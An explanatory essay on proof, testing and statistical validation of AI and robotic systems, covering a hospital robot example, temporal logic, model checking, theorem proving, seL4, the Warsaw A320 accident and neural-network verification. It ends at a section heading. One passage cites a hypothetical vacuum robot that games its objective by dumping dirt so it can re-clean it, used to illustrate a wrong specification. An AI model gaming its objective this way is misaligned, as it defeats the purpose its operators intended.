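# Verifying AI and Robotic Systems Before Deployment: Proof, Testing and Statistical Validation

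## The demand for evidence before deployment, and what its words mean

Engineers use "verification and validation" to mean gathering evidence, before a system goes into use, that it does what it should and suits its purpose. In 2016 two bodies of computer scientists, AAAI and UKCRC, told a UK House of Commons inquiry in a joint written response that it was "critical" for people to be able to "prove, test, measure and validate" robots and artificial intelligence systems before deployment. They asked for evidence of "reliability, performance, safety and ethical compliance", established "both logically and statistically/probabilistically". Most of the words in this demand have more than one meaning.

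AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international society based in California that had over 3,000 members at the time. UKCRC is the UK Computing Research Committee, an expert panel of senior researchers that belongs jointly to two British professional institutions and the council of university computing heads. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds coordinated the response for AAAI, and Erol Gelenbe of Imperial College did so for UKCRC. Neither body is a regulator or has the power to keep a product off the market.

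The sentence comes from their answer to a question about research funding. Cohn, Gelenbe and their colleagues were arguing for more research, not describing a test that products could take at the time. They called the whole field of modelling, verifying and measuring these systems "still very much in its infancy". They also called such work "a prerequisite for informed certification and regulation", reasoning that a regulator can usefully require only evidence that somebody knows how to produce. Lawmakers have since written requirements without waiting for the science to be complete.

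The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee brought the sentence to a wider public by quoting it in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), under the heading "Verification and validation". Other witnesses were no more optimistic. Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), thought that engineers could largely check important properties of static software if they were willing to pay for the tools. He said nobody really knew how to do this in general for systems that adapt. Ten years later, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still judge that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Their report came out of a workshop of specialists, who have a professional interest in open problems but no obvious motive to understate what their own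 methods can do.

### A hospital delivery robot

An example makes the terms easier to keep apart. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a wheeled robot to carry medicines and samples between the pharmacy and the wards, along corridors full of patients, visitors and staff. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It finds people with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. When the network detects a person ahead, the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared.

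During its 0.2-second reaction time, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres. It then brakes for one second, covering another 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres. It comes to rest 1.2 seconds after the report, having travelled 1.05 metres, so it stops before reaching a person standing still 1.1 metres away. If the person is walking towards the robot at the same 1.5 metres per second, they cover 1.8 metres in that time, and the robot must detect them at 2.85 metres or more to be at rest when they meet.

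Those figures hold on a dry, level floor. On a ramp or a freshly mopped floor, braking takes longer. The hospital and the supplier therefore have to agree on the robot's *operating conditions*: the places, speeds, weather, users and tasks that the approval covers. Engineers often call these the "operational design domain". Farrell and colleagues point out that many autonomous systems now in service are reliable only within carefully defined operating conditions, and they regard this restriction more often as a sensible engineering choice than as a defect.

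The *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, which a list of permitted conditions leaves out. A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly could approve the same robot for the same kind of corridor at the same speed, but the robot would meet running toddlers every hour in the children's hospital and almost never in the other. A failure rate measured in the hospital for the elderly would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the children's hospital.

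### Four qualities that come apart

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its required job for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. The international standard quoted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as an "ability" to perform without failure, which engineers express as a probability. For the hospital robot, it might be the probability that a thousand deliveries in a row all reach the right ward.

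*Performance* is how well a system does its task, measured by a score such as average delivery time or the share of people in view that the network finds. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the system does its job. *Ethical compliance* means that the system's behaviour conforms to stated moral or legal norms. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) frames it as the question of whether a system matches "ethical standards or legal rules set by regulators". Someone has to state the norm before anyone can check it. The hospital might require, for instance, that the network detect people in wheelchairs as dependably as people on foot.

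A system can have any of these qualities and lack the others. Farrell and colleagues use two terms from computer science: a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually does. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging bay is safe because it injures nobody, but it lacks liveness because it never delivers anything. It also has what they call passive safety, since it stays safe by doing nothing. Many machines lack passive safety, including a drone for inspecting underground mines in one of their case studies. The drone can lose its signal in mid-flight and must then find its own way back and land. Stopping when in doubt is a decent rule for a machine on wheels, unless it blocks the doorway of a resuscitation room, but it doesn't work for a machine in the air.

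A robot can just as easily be reliable without being safe. Suppose its required job is to arrive within four minutes, and it always does so by not slowing down for patients on crutches. Its reliability is close to perfect. Reliability is measured by counting failures to do the required job, so if whoever wrote the requirement forgot the patients, endangering them doesn't count as a failure.

Performance scores hide harm in a different way, through averaging. A test might have 1,000 pictures of people in corridors, 980 of them upright and 20 lying on the floor after a fall. Network A detects all the upright people but none of those on the floor, and scores 98%. Network B detects everyone on the floor but misses 30 upright people, roughly at random, and scores 97%. Most hospitals ought to prefer B despite its lower score, because it will often detect a person in the next camera frame after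 a random miss, while A will keep missing the fallen patient until the robot arrives. NIST asks those who measure accuracy and reliability to consider that some failures do more harm than others.

An accident in Tallinn shows how a rare error can do harm. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the vehicle and pedestrian signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. This is the company's own account, from the early days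 of an investigation. If it is right, each factor was an ordinary feature of a city street, and a test plan could have covered each one separately without ever combining them. The accident alone does not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of crossings the robots made without trouble.

### Building the system right, and building the right system

To check a system, engineers need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. *Verification* is checking that the system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the system, and the specification itself, serve the real purpose in the real setting. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the engineers' usual shorthand for verification as "Did I build the system right?" and for validation as "Did I build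 the right system?"

Their example of the difference is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its own container, it does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, forever. It meets the specification perfectly, but the specification is wrong because it should have been about how clean the floor is.

Russell and colleagues also describe a verified result as a conditional statement that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the hospital robot, φ might be that the floor is dry and level, that the person stands still, and that the network reports anyone 1.05 metres or more ahead. ψ might be that the robot comes to rest before it touches the person. A verified robot can still fall short in two ways. First, φ may be false, for example because the floor is wet or the network misses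 a patient. Second, ψ may hold and the outcome may still be bad. The Tallinn robot would have satisfied a rule against striking pedestrians, but people inside a bus were hurt. Proof cannot rule out this second kind of failure because "desirable" has no formal definition, so people who know the setting have to judge the specification.

Not everyone uses the two words this way. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines validation as showing that the system meets its safety requirements specification, which sounds much like verification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on the standard, objects that this leaves no word for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in a situation the specification does not cover. Buyers need a word for that case most, which is a good reason to prefer the wider sense. Song,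 Xue and colleagues (2025) also adopt the wider sense in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but warn that other authors' definitions are not equivalent to theirs. The matter is still open. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was again inviting comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI mean. Because definitions differ, a hospital should ask a supplier who calls a robot "validated" what it was validated against.

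The four verbs of 2016 also differ in kind. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future testing standard treats evaluation as the general activity, verification and validation as evaluations with a particular goal, and testing as one method among many. In that scheme, "validate" names a goal, while "prove" and "test" name ways of getting evidence. To prove here means to carry out *formal verification*, which is giving a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a specification in every case the model allows. To test is to run the system on chosen inputs, by a fixed and repeatable procedure, and compare what it does with what it should do. To measure is to put a number on some property, such as the braking distance or the share of people detected, with an error that the tester has to estimate.

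### Logical and statistical support

A proof covers cases that nobody has tried. The stopping-distance calculation holds for infinitely many corridors and starting points, as long as its premises are true. A conclusion supported by logic can be false only if a premise is false. The method used to check the proof must also have *soundness*, meaning that whatever it declares proved is true. A checking program with a bug may not be sound.

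Tests cannot cover this much, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. As the computing pioneer Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." If the tested cases are a fair sample of real use, however, they can support a statistical claim about how often the system fails, with a known chance that the claim is wrong.

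Such claims contain two numbers that people easily confuse. Suppose the hospital watches 3,000 deliveries and sees no failure. The supplier may then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one delivery in 1,000 fails. The one in 1,000 is a *probability of failure* and describes the robot. The 95% is a *confidence level* and describes the method of inference, which would give a correct bound at least about 95% of the time if the whole test were repeated many times. A robot that failed once in 1,000 deliveries would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot is good enough. A higher confidence level also doesn't make the robot any better. To claim the same one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the hospital needs about 4,600 deliveries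 without failure from the same machine.

Neither number protects against an unrepresentative sample. If all 3,000 deliveries took place at night in empty corridors, the arithmetic would still be correct, but it would not support a claim about daytime.

The phrase "statistically/probabilistically" joins two things that are better kept separate. Statistics estimates unknown rates from data, while probability theory derives the consequences of assumed rates, and such a derivation can be a proof. Farrell and colleagues mention probabilistic model checking, in which a program analyses a model whose steps have stated probabilities. It might prove that a delivery fails with probability below one in 1,000 if the network misses a person no more than once in 10,000 encounters. Checking that the network meets that limit still requires data.

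### What training changes

A programmer wrote the robot's braking rule, so if the robot brakes too late, another programmer can read the code and find the faulty line or wrong constant. The network learned to recognise people through training, which adjusted a great many numbers inside it until its answers on a collection of labelled pictures were mostly right. Nobody wrote a rule for what a person looks like, and no single number in the network means "person". Stephen Muggleton, who gave oral evidence for AAAI in 2016, thought learned systems needed a way to locate the exact point of failure if they were to have the strength of other engineering technologies. He added that their ability to learn from their errors might also be an advantage.

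The specification is a harder problem than the unreadable numbers. We can state precisely what it means for a robot to stop within 1.05 metres, but no one has precisely defined, in terms of camera pixels, what it means for a picture to contain a person, so there is no exact specification to prove the network correct against. AAAI and UKCRC ran into the same difficulty when they discussed autonomous weapons elsewhere in their response. They wrote that formal verification would make up for some of the missing human control, but that the difficulties were immense, above all in making sure that the weapon recognises its targets accurately.

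Large language models add a further difficulty because they are *general-purpose AI models*, which people can use for many tasks that nobody specified in advance, so even the operating conditions are hard to write down. NIST's outline states that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable", and warns recipients of evaluation results that many findings will be only probabilistic. The hospital robot's network is far smaller and has one narrow job, which makes proof more feasible, though still much harder than for the robot's braking rule.

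## Specifications and proofs about programs

Even the hospital robot's braking rule can't be proved safe until someone defines "safe" as a formula. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking computer systems.

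### From a sentence to a formula

Consider the sentence "The robot must not hit people." It leaves open whether the robot has hit a visitor who walks into it while it stands still. A formula has to settle this. Let v be the robot's speed and d its distance from the nearest person. One candidate is:

always (if v > 0, then d > 0)

This means that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving, so the visitor's bump is not a violation. If the hospital thinks the bump should count as one, it needs a different formula, and it should find that out before anyone starts a proof.

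The word "always" comes from *temporal logic*, which adds a few expressions about time to ordinary logic. "Always P" means that P holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually P" means that P holds now or at some later moment, and "next P" means that P holds one step from now. Engineers combine these, as in "always (if a nurse requests a delivery, then eventually the robot makes the delivery)". This formula allows any delay, however long, so the hospital would want to add a deadline.

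To prove an "always" formula, people usually look for an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step of the system preserves. Such a condition stays true however long the system runs.

Few engineers write temporal logic directly. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in a restricted English, with slots for the component, the timing, the required response and the conditions under which the requirement applies, and translates the result into logic. One requirement for an inspection rover is "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so "Robot shall satisfy stopped" requires only that the robot stop at some point. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues also used FRET on the software controller of an aircraft engine. Their industrial partner supplied 14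 requirements in English. The team produced 42 formal ones, drawing the additional 28 from conversations with the partner's experts and a close reading of the test cases.

A formula can also be weaker than the English requirement it replaces without anybody noticing. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 requirements for a robotic arm meant to seize spent rocket stages in orbit. One requires the planning software to generate "several candidate grasping points", but the matching formula only requires the number of candidates to be greater than or equal to zero. Every list satisfies that formula, even an empty one, so proving it is no evidence that the software generates several candidates.

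In *The Use of Formal Methods*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asks that a set of requirements be checked for consistency and relative completeness before anyone relies on it. Requirements are inconsistent if no program can satisfy them all. For example, if the hospital's safety officer wants the robot to stop whenever a person is close ahead, and the emergency department wants it never to stand still in the doorway of the resuscitation room, no program can obey both when a patient steps in front of the robot in that doorway. Requirements are relatively complete if they rule out every dangerous behaviour that their own vocabulary can express. Requirements written only in terms of speeds and distances can pass this second check and still miss the danger of a battery that gives off fumes, because their vocabulary has no term for it.

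### Model checking a home robot

In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. One system that can be checked this way is the Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a house the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. The robot chooses among behaviours such as answering the doorbell or warning the occupant that the fridge door is open. Each behaviour has a priority and starts only when its conditions hold.

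In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues first translated the robot's rules by hand into a model with a finite number of states. Each state gives a value to every variable in the model, such as the room the robot is in, the sentence it is speaking, the behaviour under way and whether the fridge is open. They let the sensor readings change arbitrarily from one state to the next, so the model contains every possible sequence of doorbell rings and television programmes. They then wrote properties in temporal logic. The first was roughly that whenever the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet alerted the user, the robot will eventually be in the living room, and eventually after that it will say that the door is open.

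The model checker, NuSMV, then looks for a run of the model that breaks the formula. For a formula of the form "always P", it needs only a path to one state where P is false. For a formula that says something "eventually" happens, it needs an endless run, which in a finite model means a path into a loop where the awaited event never happens. If the checker covers all the reachable states and finds no such run, it has proved the formula for the model. If it finds one, it can print the run as a counterexample, which the engineers can follow step by step to see what went wrong.

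Dixon and colleagues used NuSMV to check whether the Care-O-bot would always give its fridge warning eventually. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and NuSMV took 11.1 seconds to find the property false. They had expected this result. Answering the doorbell has priority 70 and the fridge warning has priority 60, so a bell that keeps ringing at the wrong moments can delay the warning forever. When they added the condition that the robot has already selected the warning as its next behaviour, the property was true, because no other behaviour can interrupt the warning once it has begun.

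Earlier work on the same robot had proved several properties, none of which Dixon and colleagues could prove in the new model. One difference they give is that in the earlier model the doorbell never rang and one person's choices were the only source of variation. As a result, only one behaviour could start at a time. Both sets of results can be correct because each concerns its own model, but a buyer who had read only the earlier results would have had more confidence in the robot than the later ones justify.

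The newer model also leaves things out. It ignores delays of a minute or less and uses 15-minute steps to count the hour before the robot suggests watching television. A proof that the robot eventually speaks therefore does not show whether it takes ten seconds or fifty. Finer steps would make the model larger. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so twenty can multiply it by about a million. This growth is the main practical limit of model checking. It is also why listing states does not work for the braking rule, where speed and distance can take infinitely many values.

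### Proving the stopping distance

*Theorem proving* handles infinitely many cases by reasoning with symbols. A person, a program, or both derive the desired formula from axioms, one inference at a time, and a program checks that every inference follows the rules.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera, which can handle proofs about software decisions and continuous motion together. The paper models the robot and its surroundings as a loop. In each pass, every person or other obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to a limit V. The robot brakes, stays where it is, or, if a distance test permits, accelerates along a newly chosen curve. Everything then moves for at most ε seconds before the robot can choose again.

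The property they proved is *passive safety*: if contact occurs, the robot is at rest. This is a narrower idea than the passive safety of a machine that can always stay safe by doing nothing. It matches the formula given earlier for the hospital, "if v > 0, then d > 0", but that formula is not an invariant. It holds when the robot is one centimetre from a patient at full speed, and a moment later it doesn't. The proof needs a stronger condition that leaves room to brake. With b for the braking power, the condition is that whenever the robot is moving,

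d > v²/2b + Vv/b

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far a person can walk towards it during the v/b seconds that braking takes.

For a robot that drives straight ahead at constant speed until it brakes, the proof is short enough to give in full. At the start the robot is at rest, so the condition demands nothing. Suppose next that the robot is moving, the condition holds, and the robot brakes for t seconds. Its speed falls to v − bt, it covers vt − bt²/2, and the person covers at most Vt. Subtracting both distances from the old gap leaves a gap greater than (v − bt)²/2b + V(v − bt)/b, which is the same condition with the new speed in place of the old. Suppose instead that the robot drives on. The program permits this only if

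d > v²/2b + Vv/b + ε(v + V)

In ε seconds the gap can shrink by at most ε(v + V), so the condition still holds when the robot next chooses. Every step therefore preserves the condition. Its right-hand side is positive whenever the robot moves, so a moving robot never touches anyone. Mitsch and colleagues proved the theorem for curved paths and for a robot that may be speeding up when the danger appears.

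With the hospital robot's braking power of 1.5 metres per second squared and its reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the last formula gives the distance at which the robot must detect a person ahead:

| Assumed top speed of people | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standing still) | 1.05 m | 0.18 m |
| 1.6 m/s (walking) | 2.97 m | 1.04 m |
| 3 m/s (running) | 4.65 m | 1.78 m |

The first figure is the stopping distance from the original example. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second adds 1.92 metres while the robot stops.

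The theorem holds for every value of V, but the hospital has to choose one for its corridor. Suppose it chooses 1.6 and a child runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second. The robot starts to react when the child is 2.97 metres away, and they collide about 0.7 seconds later, with the robot still moving at half its original speed. The theorem is still true, but one of its premises was false in that corridor. Choosing 3 would be safer, but the robot would then need 4.65 metres of clear floor at full speed, so it would often crawl or stop in a busy ward. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness properties, for example that a robot under these rules can still reach its waypoints and cross an intersection.

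The initial condition matters as much as the speed, because the theorem covers only a robot that starts at rest. If the software crashes and restarts while the robot is rolling down a ramp, the theorem does not cover what happens next.

Passive safety is weaker than the hospital's goal of no collisions at all, but that goal cannot be proved in any model where other things move freely, because it is false there. A visitor looking at a phone can walk into a parked robot. Even if the robot tries to move away, people can be faster than it is or approach from two sides at once. Mitsch and colleagues did prove that the robot never collides with fixed obstacles. For moving obstacles, a guarantee of no collisions requires an assumption about how they behave.

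They went one step in that direction with *passive friendly safety*. A robot with only passive safety may dart in front of a porter pushing a bed, as long as it has stopped by the time the bed hits it. A robot with passive friendly safety stops far enough away for the other party to stop as well. If the bed is moving at 1.6 metres per second, and the porter takes one second to react and then slows it by 0.8 metres per second squared, that adds 3.2 metres to the 2.97. The stronger guarantee also depends on two more assumptions, about how quickly the porter reacts and how well the bed brakes.

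### How much of the machine a proof covers

The stopping-distance theorem is about a control rule and a model of motion. How the wheels actually turn also depends on the program text, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, and the processor that executes them. Ladkin notes that the team may change the design after the proof, the compiler may produce behaviour subtly different from what the text suggests, and the processor may not execute an instruction as the compiler's developers expected.

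The best-known attempt to carry a proof from an abstract specification down to a working program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that allocates memory and processor time to all the others, so a mistake in it can undo their protections. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues describe writing an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, then a more detailed one that includes the data structures, and then the program itself in 8,700 lines of C. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they showed that the C program does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes and never writes to memory through an invalid address.

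Those assumptions covered the compiler, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. It uncovered 144 defects in C code where earlier testing had found 16, which is a good argument for the method regardless of the final theorem's value. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from the assumptions by proving that the machine instructions match the C program.

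The hardware remained on the list of assumptions. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. The seL4 team had already also proved that the kernel keeps one program's data from another, but that proof explicitly excluded timing leaks. The attacks used a channel outside the proof's model, so they did not refute the theorem.

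The debris-removal arm is a more typical case. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues rewrote two components of the existing Python software in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and did not verify the Python program itself. One component cleans up the camera's three-dimensional image, and the other picks the best grasp. They wrote simplified versions of the library functions that Dafny lacked. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas Python rounds. The proofs cover 5 of the 20 requirements, but not the rule that the vehicle must not collide with its target.

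A program can satisfy a requirement without serving its purpose. For example, the cleaning step must never return an empty image. To make this provable, the team had a filter return an unfiltered copy of its input whenever filtering would have removed everything. The requirement now holds in all cases, but the proof does not show whether the arm can pick a good grasp from an unfiltered image.

The team checked further requirements with runtime monitors, in simulation and on a physical test bed. Farrell and colleagues note in their 2026 workshop report that the experiments exposed gaps between requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation and what the hardware could do. A simulator and a proof can rely on the same wrong assumptions about the arm, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

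### Two objections to program proof

In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a tool could determine whether any given program will ever command full speed. If we add the line "command full speed" to the end of a program that never touches the motors, the new program gives that command if and only if the original finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

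Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always gives a correct answer for every program. People sometimes cite it as if it made verification hopeless, but engineers can still prove things about one particular program, as the seL4 team did, and can write programs with the proof in mind. The theorem also allows a sound tool that sometimes answers "don't know". It does not apply to a finite model such as the Care-O-bot's, because a search through finitely many states has to end. The theorem mainly affects regulators, who can never have a tool that accepts any supplier's code and always returns a correct verdict.

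De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised a different doubt in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, taught it, simplified it and used it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody will read them for pleasure or reuse them, so they can never earn that kind of trust. They also pointed out that the specification of a real program is likely to be as long and untidy as the program.

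Machine checking answers the first complaint fairly well. Nobody needs to read the roughly 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof and its supporting libraries, because every inference is checked by a small core of Isabelle that experts have examined and many other projects rely on. The social process that De Millo and his colleagues thought essential centers on the tool. Machine checking does less to answer their second complaint. The abstract specification of seL4 is nearly 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of the C program, and a machine cannot check whether it describes the kernel that people want.

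### The Warsaw landing

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the specification and the program. Both depend on a simplified model of the world, but the computer acts in the world itself, including everything the model omits. His opening example was the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which in October 1960 reported a massive Soviet attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Because nobody had considered the moon, the software could have met its specification and still raised the false alarm.

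An accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows the same gap in a system that controlled a machine. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died. After an A320 lands, spoilers and thrust reversers help slow the aircraft. Spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift, and reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's designers therefore wanted these devices to work only on the ground, so they needed a precise condition for "on the ground".

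The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) states that the reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or wheel speeds above 72 knots at both main gears.

Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. The left gear registered nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. In between, the right wheels and the nose wheel had touched the runway, but by the formula the aircraft was still in the air. The pilots had already set the reverser levers to full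 but could not override the lock-out. The aircraft reached the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The investigators found the aircraft serviceable. As far as their report shows, the braking logic did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the software met its specification could have succeeded without preventing the crash. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they had continued a landing that was too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away. It did not call the specification wrong, but it said that design features had "limited the feasibility of applying available braking systems" and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. The Independent reported that Airbus had denied early on that a design fault caused the crash.

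Still, "both shock absorbers compressed" was a poor stand-in for "on the ground" during that landing, so the specification failed in the sense of validation. The right specification is harder to identify. A looser condition would have allowed braking sooner at Warsaw, but it would also have made it easier for a reverser to open in flight. Earlier braking might not have saved the aircraft either, because the wings were still carrying part of its weight and the tyres were sliding on water.

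Formal specification can help here even without a proof. After the accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* turned the crew operating manual's description of the brakes into formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps in that description. Once the word "both" is in a formula, a pilot can see it and ask about landings on one wheel. The best reply to Smith is that other people can challenge an assumption once it is written down. No method gives engineers a complete picture of the world, and people who choose test cases can forget the moon just as easily as people who write specifications.

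### Proofs and physical machines

James Fetzer made the most radical objection, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A program can be an abstract object, like a theorem, or something that causes events in a physical computer. Logic can establish facts about the abstract program, but only experience can show that the chips behave as it describes. Because a proof concerns only a model of the machine, Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee how a running program will perform.

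The article drew many hostile letters, although many verification researchers accept its central premise. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in a model but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". The disagreement is over how much this matters. Structural engineers also calculate with models of bridges, and because real steel may contain flaws, they test the steel rather than give up the calculations.

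Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the relation between proof and machine as a formula. If the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this model together with this machine in these surroundings, then the machine satisfies the guarantee. Proof can establish the first condition. Fetzer was right that it cannot establish the second, which requires measurement, but the proof shows engineers what to measure. For the hospital robot, they need the top speed of people in the corridors, the longest reaction time, and the weakest braking on any floor the robot will use. If a freshly mopped floor halves the braking power, the distance the robot needs for a walking person rises from 2.97 to 5.32 metres.

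Li and colleagues collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. They found that researchers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. For the hospital robot, the proof of the braking rule assumes that the network has reported every walking person by the time they are 2.97 metres away.

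## Proofs about neural networks

Nobody can prove that the hospital robot's network reports every walking person in time, because "a person" has no exact definition in pixels. Researchers prove narrower statements instead. They treat the network as a function f that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers f(x), and they choose a set of inputs X and a condition P on the outputs. The statement to prove is:

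for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

For a network that steers an aircraft, X might be every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and P might be that the network outputs a command to turn. For an image classifier, X is usually the set of all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and P is that the label stays the same. Researchers call the second property *local robustness* and study it because a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer.

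### A network small enough to check by hand

A network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights that training has set, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

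h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

*Bound propagation* carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, so a sound tool has to return "don't know". The bound is weak because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ separately, although they depend on the same difference and cannot both be large.

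*Branch and bound* cuts X into pieces and bounds y on each piece separately. Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. Where x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these two pieces, so y never exceeds 1, as claimed. A claim that y never exceeds 0.9 would be false, so further cutting could not prove it, and the tool would search for a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

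Better bounds can make the cutting unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 in a single step. This method is called *linear bound propagation* because it carries straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to cut.

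An older approach is to solve the problem exactly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Every ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks the claim. The tiny network has only four combinations to try, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore postpones choosing which units are active. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and corrects the violations as it searches. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when these corrections fail to resolve the violation, and in practice it never had to split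 many.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, since a ReLU network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. A verifier can therefore be *complete*, meaning that it eventually proves every true statement. But because the problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm solves it quickly in the worst case. Better tools have made many networks easy to check, but a regulator couldn't count on an answer by a given date for every network a supplier submits.

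### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

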